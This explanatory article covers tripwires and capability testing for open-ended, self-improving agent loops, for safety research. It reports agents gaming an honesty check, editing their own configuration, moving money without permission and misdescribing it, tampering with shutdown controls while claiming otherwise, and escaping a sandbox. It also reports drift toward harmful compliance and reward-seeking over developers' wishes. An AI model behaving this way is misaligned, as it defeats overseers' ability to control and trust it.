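# Dangerous-capability tripwires during open-ended training runs

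## Open-ended training runs and the idea of a tripwire

An open-ended training run is a machine-learning process that repeatedly makes new agents, tasks or skills out of earlier ones and has no fixed end goal. In ordinary training, developers choose a dataset or a reward, run the optimiser until the score stops improving, and examine the one model that comes out. An open-ended run has no natural stopping point and no single product. It stores what it makes in an archive, from which it draws its next starting points, and nobody can list in advance everything that the entries may learn to do. One proposal for supervising such a run is a tripwire, which is a measurement that developers take during the run, with a threshold and an action that they decide on before anyone sees the result.

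In this setting, an agent is a model's weights, the code around the model, its memory and its tools, all acting together as one unit. A lineage is an agent together with its ancestors and descendants. A stepping stone is an archived agent or skill that later ones build on, regardless of how useful it is on its own.

### One turn of the loop

Most open-ended loops repeat some version of the same cycle:

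1. Draw a parent from the archive, usually with better odds for entries that score well or have few offspring.
2. Vary it, by changing its parameters, its code or the task it faces.
3. Score the result on a set of tasks.
4. Describe how the result behaves, apart from how well it scores (many algorithms sort the archive by such descriptions and keep only the best agent of each kind).
5. Store the newcomer or discard it.

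*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this type in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwinian version tests each change on a coding benchmark instead. The archive starts with one agent, which consists of a language model whose weights never change, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files.

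For the draw, each agent $i$ gets a weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.047, so roughly a tenth of the chance. But once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, and the two are nearly level. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

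To create a child, a separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, picks one general improvement and writes it up like a request in a software project. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the request. Every child attempts ten tasks, those that can still edit code attempt fifty more, and on one benchmark the very best attempt another 140. The algorithm has no step that describes behaviour. It stores every child that runs and can still edit code, however low its score, and discards the rest, which was about half of all children on the main benchmark.

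That benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second run, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

The archive accounts for much of this. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and always built on the latest working agent, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%. When they kept it but always chose the best scorer to build on, the score reached 39.7%. Twice in the eventual winner's lineage, an agent scored lower than its parent. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, some weak ancestors that a simpler search would have dropped introduced features that led to later breakthroughs. A low score is therefore no reason for a supervisor to stop watching an agent, because its later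 descendants may be the ones that matter.

Testing the underlying model alone would not have helped much either. When both agents ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The difference comes entirely from the code the loop wrote around the model, so the test needs to cover the whole agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly open-ended, since its tasks, model, rule for selecting parents and procedure for proposing improvements stay fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents rewrite that procedure as well, and its method also works outside coding, for instance in designing rewards for simulated robots. In the main experiments, the tasks were still fixed and the agents still could not change parent selection or scoring, a restriction the developers defend partly on safety grounds.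 *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) belongs to the same family of self-improving coding agents.

Other loops generate the tasks too. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) discusses two of them. POET trains a population of agents, pairs each with a terrain that also evolves, and occasionally moves agents between terrains. Some agents learn to cross terrain that agents trained directly on it could not. AdA trains an agent in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants and favours the variants from which the agent can currently learn most. A supervisor who writes the tests at the start of such a run has to guess what tasks will come up as well as what the agents will be like.

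### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues also give the most precise definition of open-endedness in this literature. A system produces a sequence of artifacts: agents, designs, proofs, anything. An observer watches and tries to predict what comes next. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if

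$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that for an observer who stops learning at $t$, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that a longer look at the past always helps. A system is open-ended for that observer when both conditions hold.

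A television example shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. If the screen shows uniform noise, the observer can learn from it for a while, but sees nothing new after working out that it is noise. If someone keeps switching the set to random, unrelated channels, each switch is a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues also stress that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse cannot learn from them and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in them. Open-endedness also depends on the time horizon. AdA's novelty flattens after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of a month. The "for all $t$" in the formulas describes an ideal that real systems approximate for a limited time.

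Whoever writes the safety tests for a run is an observer in this sense. The novelty condition is a problem for tests that are never revised, but the learnability condition is more encouraging, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. Neither condition covers danger, so an agent can be very surprising but harmless, or predictable but dangerous.

### Why one check settles little

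Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take over this definition and add harm to it. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that an artifact $A$ does, and $M_t$ the observer's predictive model at time $t$. The estimated risk of an artifact that appears later, at $t'$, is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

and the observer accepts the artifact if this risk is no higher than a limit $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time when

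$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_{t^*}) \quad\text{for some } t<t'<t^*.$$

A certificate that one artifact is within the limit applies only to that artifact. Even if the certificate is correct, a later artifact from the same system can exceed the limit, so it is a mistake to read the certificate as covering the whole system.

The formula describes the milder case. Both risks are estimates made at time $t$, so the observer who approves the earlier artifact could in principle foresee that the later one will be too risky. The worse case is when the estimate is wrong. At time $t$ the later agent looks harmless, or nobody has thought of it, and only a test of the finished agent reveals the risk. The novelty condition points towards this case, because predictions made at a fixed time get worse the further the loop runs.

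A check before the run therefore covers the first agent and perhaps its near relatives. A check after the run is hard to schedule, because a process without an end goal has no obvious end. By the time somebody declares the run over, every agent in the archive has already run code, and a dangerous skill that appeared early may have passed to hundreds of descendants. The check may still find the skill, but too late to limit what the agents did in the meantime.

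Sheth and colleagues relay a report about OpenClaw, a widely used autonomous agent, which scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. No one noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This is a single anecdote about a deployed agent and didn't involve an open-ended loop. But the agent accidentally edited the file meant to steer it, which is something self-modifying loops are designed to do.

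### A measurement, a threshold and an agreed action

As a tripwire for a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, developers might test a sample of new agents each night on fifty exercises in finding security flaws. If any agent solved more than ten, the loop would pause and draw no further parents from that agent's lineage until a named person had reviewed it. In this example, the measurement is the set of exercises, the threshold is ten, and the action is the pause.

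A tripwire needs a threshold, because monitoring alone leaves somebody to look at a curve and form an opinion. It also needs an agreed action. Otherwise, crossing the threshold only starts an argument, at the moment when a pause costs most and the results look most exciting. Agreeing in advance matters because people can then decide before anyone has become attached to the agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with time limits, while the developers monitored performance and code changes and an archive recorded which agents descended from which. The time limit was a small tripwire, since it forced a stop at a set maximum, but it measured duration, not ability. None of the safeguards that Zhang and colleagues list triggers an action at a set level of dangerous capability. They suggest that an unmodifiable part of the system could evaluate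 and halt the rest, but leave this for later work. They found no harmful behaviour, although Sakana AI reports that some agents gamed a check on their honesty.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the word "tripwire" for AI safety in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he meant a test that developers run without the AI system's knowledge, and that shuts the system down if it crosses some boundary. The test could check behaviour, ability or content, and bait might tempt a badly disposed system into revealing itself. Bostrom listed tripwires among methods that limit what an AI can do, along with sealing it off from the world and deliberately holding back its abilities. The summary adds its own comment that such methods gain time but do not by themselves make a powerful system safe to use.

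A decade later, the word was being used in corporate policy with a slightly different meaning. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses it to describe "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place or delay deployment or development. The tripwire is the capability itself, such as the ability to talk a non-expert through making a biological weapon. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) also begins its model commitment with the choice of a tripwire capability. By December 2024, Karnofsky counted three developers with fairly detailed frameworks of this sort (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and sixteen companies that had announced plans for one.

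Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and base key decisions on, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A test that is easier to run can replace a limit eval if failing it is strong evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. Such substitutes are especially useful in a loop with thousands of agents, where running the limit eval every time would be impractical.

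Neither version quite fits an open-ended run. Bostrom's tripwire monitors one system, and an if-then commitment usually applies to a model that a company is about to train or release. An open-ended run produces a stream of agents without releasing any, and many of them exist for only one scoring round. Capabilities therefore have to be measured during the run, with both Bostrom's automatic stop and Karnofsky's explicit list of capabilities.

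### Capability and propensity

An agent's capabilities are what it can do when pushed to do its best, while its propensities are what it tends to do without being pushed. For example, a coding agent that can break into a server when instructed has a capability. If it breaks into the scoring server unprompted because that raises its score, it also has a propensity. Capabilities and propensities require different tests, and passing one test is weak evidence that the agent would pass the other.

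The orthogonality thesis, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses in the context of open-ended search, offers philosophical support for the split. It holds that an agent's ability to pursue aims is independent of which aims it pursues, so a very able agent could have trivial or terrible ones. The thesis is about what is possible, and in an actual loop ability and aims may well be correlated because the same selection shapes both.

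Ecoffet and colleagues add a reason to expect surprises in propensity. They distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced humans who like sugar and use birth control. An open-ended loop has gaps between all three. Its designer wants useful agents, rewards a benchmark score or novelty as a rough stand-in, and gets agents whose tendencies only partly match the reward. Most of Karnofsky's tripwires concern capability, which makes sense for a model that many strangers will use. Propensity should also be tested separately in a loop where agents edit code all day without a user.

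### Can anyone supervise such a loop?

Ecoffet and colleagues see a basic tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies that want the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the second, a central agency decides who works on what and who learns of it. The second would probably make little progress, but the first might publish instructions for making a weapon along with its other findings. They argue that running an open-ended search is more like regulating an economy than designing a product, because the person running it sets incentives and has to wait to see the results.

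Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that the products of an open-ended process can be easy to shape afterwards. Cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, did great ecological damage and failed to control the pest. The comparison favours repeated measurement, because the breeders looked at every generation and chose again, while nobody could recall the toads. The foxes show that selection works, but a tripwire only stops a run and does not steer it, so they do not quite show that a threshold works.

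Ecoffet and colleagues also ask whether a search can find the good regions without ever evaluating a catastrophic candidate. A tripwire cannot solve this problem because it measures agents that already exist. It can keep a dangerous agent from having descendants, but it cannot prevent that agent from appearing. If running the agent even once is dangerous, only the sandbox helps.

Some researchers doubt that the supervision is necessary because populations of interacting agents may settle into cooperation by themselves, making open-endedness a way to find stable and beneficial arrangements. Sheth and colleagues answer that coordination is no evidence of safety. What holds in a controlled experiment may not hold over a long, loosely constrained run, and collective dynamics can amplify a failure as easily as dampen it. Their reply is sound, though limited, since agents can cooperate on something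 their developers would hate. A related argument is that open-ended methods are good for safety because they turn up unusual failures in other systems. Sheth and colleagues grant this benefit but reply that the same inventiveness produces failures that are harder to foresee.

The sceptics' objection is harder to answer. They argue that constraints on such systems will either fail or suppress the novelty that makes the systems worth running, and that too much caution delays useful science. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to constrain development broadly, only to analyse the risks early enough to avoid worse failures and a regulatory backlash. This answers the complaint about delay but barely addresses the prediction that constraints will fail. Sheth and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can maximise safety, speed and novelty at the same time.

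Tripwires restrict open-ended search somewhat less than constraints in general, because a tripwire leaves the search alone until it fires. Before then, it mostly adds time and expense, with very little loss of novelty. It can still fail if the test misses the skill or if the loop moves faster than the people who read the results. *Hyperagents* raises the second concern about its own line of work, warning that self-modifying systems could evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit them. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, such a system would also stop being open-ended from the human point of view once people could no longer understand its artifacts, because those artifacts would no longer be learnable for them. Whether people can supervise the system therefore depends partly on how often they can check the results.

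### An example run

To put numbers on that question, suppose a loop has 5,000 agents in its archive and makes 500 new ones a day, and that a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and propensities costs $200 per agent. These figures are invented, but the price is at least a plausible order of magnitude. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with one model, and 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5 with a cheaper one.

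Testing the whole archive once costs

$$5{,}000 \times \$200 = \$1{,}000{,}000,$$

and testing every newcomer costs

$$500 \times \$200 = \$100{,}000 \text{ a day}.$$

After ten days the new agents have cost as much as the original archive, and after a month three times as much. If the loop keeps every agent, the archive has doubled by day ten, so a second pass over it then costs $2 million.

The real experiment was far smaller than the example run. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents in about two weeks for roughly $22,000. Fully testing all 80 at $200 each would have added $16,000, raising the cost by nearly three quarters. A laboratory might accept that for a single careful study. In the example run, a more ordinary testing budget of $10,000 a day would cover only 50 of the 500 new agents, so someone would have to choose which ones to test.

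## How abilities and behaviour change while a loop runs

How much a supervisor learns from testing 50 out of 500 new agents each day depends on how agents change between tests. If a dangerous tendency grows gradually, the measurements form a trend that the supervisor can notice even when most agents go untested. With a sudden jump, the measurements stay level until one agent is very different from its predecessors. Some traits also spread because they earn reward in many tasks at once, and they can spread without lowering any score that the loop records.

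Most of the measurements come from single agents that learn from experience or single models in training, neither of which has an archive of competing lineages. The results therefore show what can change, but not how often it would change in an open-ended loop.

### Drift from harmless experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents that write a short lesson into memory after each task. Before a new task, the agent looks up the three most relevant lessons and reads them along with its instructions. The underlying model's weights never change. Zhao and colleagues built these agents on seven models and had them gather experience only from harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated house. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how many they carried out.

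In the first experiment, the memory stayed frozen during testing. It held lessons from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks. These are the percentages of harmful tasks that the agents carried out without the memory and with it:

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
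| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

BrowserART has 100 test cases and the other two have a few hundred each, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. But all 21 comparisons show a rise, which would be unlikely by chance. The average rise is about 12 points on BrowserART, 8 in the household and 3 on Agent-SafetyBench. Claude had the lowest rates on both web tests and the highest in the household, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of a good result in another.

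In the second experiment, the memory grew as the agent worked, and Zhao and colleagues repeated the household safety test every 20 steps. Harmful compliance rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its initial level. In a longer web run with Qwen3-32B, it seemed to climb more slowly, from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps. A supervisor who sets up a tripwire but takes the first measurement after the early rise will mistake the raised level for normal.

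Three annotators read cases in which harmless lessons in the agent's memory had turned a safe response into a harmful one. Usually the lessons had supplied a generic routine for completing tasks, or an action that is safe in one place and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. They hardly ever covered when to stop. In the remaining cases, the memory had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously botched. This was the main cause in 39% of cases for Claude in the household setting. Those agents had gained capability more than a new willingness to do harm, and some of their earlier responses had been safe only because they failed at the task.

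A longer prompt can also make a model perform worse, whatever the prompt contains. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons for five of the models and padded the instructions to the same length. On BrowserART, the five models' average was 41.2% at the start, 53.4% with the lessons and 42.6% with the padding. In the household, the corresponding figures were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%. The control is imperfect because the padding, written by GPT-4o, kept the safety requirements and added clarifications and constraints, which may have made some agents more careful. But that effect would have to be very large to account for the whole gap on BrowserART.

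Because agents in real use also receive harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the stream and controlled which records of those tasks the memory kept. When it kept only records of the agent complying, harmful compliance continued to rise. Keeping records of refusals limited the rise, even when the memory also contained records of compliance, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that refused everything would score perfectly on a tripwire that counted only harmful compliance, so supervisors also need to measure ordinary usefulness.

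### Four routes of change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) separately tested four parts of an agent that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, meaning how the agent arranges its successive calls to a model.

Absolute-Zero is the closest thing to an open-ended loop in their experiments. One model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, and trains on the results. Every version they tested became less safe, even though the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they tested two of the models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, the share of safe answers fell gradually. A computer-use agent trained on tasks that targeted its recent failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

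The memory route produced a much larger change. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds distilling strategies from its work on software issues. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In their workflow test, Shao and colleagues ran a search algorithm for 20 iterations to find a better workflow for solving ordinary programming exercises. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and combined them. With it, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step was biased toward detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious code, the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful.

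The evidence on tools differs because it includes no measurement from before the agent started changing. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 test cases in which they could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. These results show a weakness that a loop could exploit or pass on, but they don't show that the weakness grew during a loop.

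Cheap repairs recovered only part of the loss:

| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first repair was a short round of safety training. The second was an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, and the third was a safety instruction for the combining step. Each instruction restored roughly a quarter of the lost refusals. A warning about unsafe tools worked better, raising refusals from 7.28% to 69.0% for the most cautious model. Shao and colleagues also propose a security scan for tools that agents build themselves and a second check each time a tool is reused, but they did not test either. More thorough repairs might do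 better, but these results are a good reason to keep earlier versions of an agent to go back to.

### Sudden jumps

The same experiments showed abrupt change as well as drift. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund at some point after round 50, received a high rating for it, and from then on treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was one simulation, and ten queries are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but it is a clear example of a single rewarded event changing how an agent behaves in later cases.

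In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, a well-known older example, two teams of agents kept making the game harder for each other. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. The simulated world contained walls, boxes and ramps, but the agents earned no reward for using them.

Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through a series of strategies. At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, so the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. The seekers started climbing onto boxes and riding them to the hiders' shelter, which the developers called box surfing. Finally, the hiders locked everything before building a shelter.

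A designer who put boxes and ramps into the game might have expected agents to build shelters and climb ramps, but the developers had not realised that box surfing was possible. The simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box it was standing on. In other versions of the game, hiders exploited faults in the simulated physics to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air.

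Whether such a change counts as a jump depends partly on how often someone tests for it. Once an agent has stumbled on a new strategy, its use may spread fairly smoothly over millions of games, but a supervisor who tests once a day may see it appear all at once. Before the first agent surfed on a box, even someone who had thought of measuring box surfing would have had no rate to extrapolate from.

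### Traits that pay in many tasks

The tasks in a loop may vary widely, but all of them have to be scored, so a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help a model on almost any task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. It is hard to detect from ordinary results because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

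To separate them, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes. They take two copies of it and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader prefers some behaviour $f$ and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same task. If the first copy shows behaviour $f$ at a rate $p$ and the second copy at a rate $q$, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

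$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. The documents have to give the two conflicting preferences, because a model given only the grader's preference may reasonably infer that the developer shares it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to satisfy a known party and confirmed that the method could identify which one.

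They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. By the formula, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

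The coding tests are evidence against the explanation that later versions are simply better at applying what they have read. During the run, across 14 of these tests, the model tended increasingly to follow the grader over users or developers on matters such as quotation marks. When the documents set other parties against each other, with no grader involved, its preference between them changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, though, and this is one training run of one model. The effect also does not seem to be universal. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project, so its result is not conclusive.

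There is some theory about when it should happen. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how reinforcement learning changes the probability $\pi_i$ of a particular solution. Without its noise and correction terms, it has the form

$$\Delta\pi_i\approx\eta\,\pi_i\sum_j\pi_jK_{ij}A_j.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the training step, $A_j$ is the advantage that solution $j$ has in the scoring, and $K_{ij}$ is how much training on $j$ also shifts solution $i$. Similar equations in biology describe how competing types spread through a population. A solution spreads faster if it is already common and if successes elsewhere carry over to it. A correct but less general solution can become less common.

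The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to apply this reasoning to reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from several organisations, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on different training pipelines and models. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address the root cause.

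A made-up calculation shows why more varied training could favour a general habit. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of a successful habit by 1.01 wherever the habit applies, and that a run has 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only there and a general habit both gain a factor of

$$1.01^{1000}\approx 21{,}000.$$

If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the general habit still gains the full factor, so its odds can rise from 1:10,000 to about 2:1. Each specialised trick gets only ten rounds, and its odds grow by about 10%. This assumes that what a model learns about the habit in one task carries over to the others, a qualification also made in a reader's comment on *Physics of RL*. If little carries over, much of the general habit's advantage disappears.

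Loops that generate their own tasks make training more varied. If the hypothesis about diverse training holds for them, they should favour reward-seeking more strongly than training on a narrow set of tasks would, and adding more tasks would not remove it as long as the same sort of scorer judges them all. This prediction could fail in several ways. The equations describe updates to a model's weights, whereas a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves the weights alone and selects among versions of the code. A loop that also rewards novelty may keep unusual agents that selection on score alone would eliminate. The same pressure also favours good general habits, such as reading the instructions carefully.

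Something similar could happen without training the model's weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes repeated selection of locally successful changes as a possible cause of drift. A change that was useful in one case may not be safe to reuse elsewhere, and if the loop's selection rule has no information about that risk, it will keep the change anyway.

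### What each pattern demands of a tripwire

Drift is the easier pattern to catch, provided that measurements start before the loop does and the supervisor compares each agent with the original one. Comparing agents only with their parents can miss slow changes. Suppose a rule pauses the loop whenever a child's rate of carrying out harmful tasks is at least two percentage points higher than its parent's. A lineage that gets worse by one point per generation never triggers the rule, but after 20 generations it is 20 points worse. The supervisor should also follow individual lineages, because the average over a large archive can stay flat while one branch deteriorates.

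Slow drift takes a lot of test cases to see. In the long run with Qwen3-32B, harmful compliance rose by about three points on a test with 657 cases. If the cases were a random sample, one measurement near 52% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{657}}\approx 0.019,$$

or about two points. A single before-and-after comparison could easily miss a rise of three. Repeated measurements along the run are more informative, and reusing the same cases removes some of the noise. Chen and colleagues likewise argue for measuring safety over a sequence of changes, and for checking whether a problem comes back after the agent resumes adapting.

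Reward-seeking needs its own test, because the loop's score may rise as the trait spreads. The test has to create a situation in which the scorer rewards something different from what the developer wants, as the promise test did. Without such a conflict, the test may not detect any reward-seeking.

Plotting results more carefully doesn't help predict a jump. The customer-service agent's results up to round 50 gave no warning of what would happen by round 60. A tripwire can catch such a change only by testing an agent that has already changed, so the damage depends on how much the agent and its descendants do before the next test.

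## Testing agents for dangerous capabilities and propensities during a run

An agent that stores a lesson after every task will also store lessons from a safety test, unless its supervisors prevent this. If the agent then returns to the archive, its descendants can inherit what it learned in the test, such as how to break into servers. Supervisors therefore need to test a copy of the agent and delete it afterwards.

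### One test session

Most of the procedure already exists in EvoPathBench, a benchmark for agents that revise their own memories and skills, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. Their tasks come from trading, but similar steps would work for dangerous capabilities:

1. Freeze the agent and copy all of it. Chen and colleagues count its model parameters, memory, tools and workflow as parts of the agent, and a copy that lacks any of the four is a different agent.
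2. Place the copy in a sandbox with invented files, accounts and services, and make its memory read-only so that one task cannot influence the next.
3. Give it tasks that the loop has never used to train or select agents, and let it try each one several times.
4. Score each attempt by what the copy has changed or obtained in the sandbox.
5. Keep the scores where neither the agents nor the loop's selection rule can read them, and delete the copy.

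This makes it a held-back test, meaning the loop doesn't use its results to choose which agents to keep. The results affect the loop only when a score crosses the threshold and triggers the tripwire.

Questioning the bare model would be much less work than testing the agent, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a model's answers predict how an agent built around it will act. The paper presents its evidence as preliminary.

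The fourth step matters because agents' own reports are unreliable. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents on simulated office work. One agent moved another team's money without permission, then described this as a "finance-approved credit transfer". Another changed the shutdown controls, then said it had avoided bypassing them. The researchers don't conclude that either agent meant to deceive, but a supervisor who read only the final messages would have found nothing wrong with either run.

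Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an external test in which Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but the agents most likely to escape a sandbox are the ones a cyber tripwire is meant to detect.

### What the battery contains

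Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed testing models for both capability and propensity. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber attack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, AI development, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. They also suggested running the tests at regular intervals during training and pausing if the results were worrying enough, but they didn't set the numerical threshold that a tripwire needs.

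One rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims are bad. This assumption suits an open-ended loop because a reassuring result on a propensity test may not hold for agents descended from the one tested.

The table gives one task of each kind. The self-replication, persuasion and AI research tasks are simplified illustrations, and the others follow existing benchmarks.

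| Tested for | Example task | What the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Retrieve a hidden string from a practice system | Whether the agent has the string |
| Biology and chemistry | Answer harmless questions on related knowledge | Correct answers |
| Self-replication | Start a copy of itself on a mock cloud service | Whether the copy runs |
| Persuasion | Change the opinions of simulated people | Opinions before and after |
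| AI research | Improve a small model on a fixed computing budget | The small model's score |
| Deception | Serve a customer when there is an incentive to misstate the rules | False statements about a written rule |
| Rule-breaking | Keep a service running when its budget is too small | Money taken without approval |
| Power-seeking | Finish an analysis before its machine shuts down | Changes to the shutdown controls |

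Cyber tests are the easiest to score, because the agent either has the string or doesn't. Developers now use several at once. In July 2026, Anthropic reported five for Claude Opus 5, along with tests by the UK AI Security Institute on a simulated network. Opus 5 had become better at finding software weaknesses but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A single cyber score would obscure that difference, so the two skills probably need separate tripwires.

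For biology and chemistry, a common choice is WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that also covers cyber security. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D and takes the most probable letter as the answer, even if the model would have refused. This measures knowledge without distortion from refusals, but it doesn't show whether the agent could guide someone through laboratory work.

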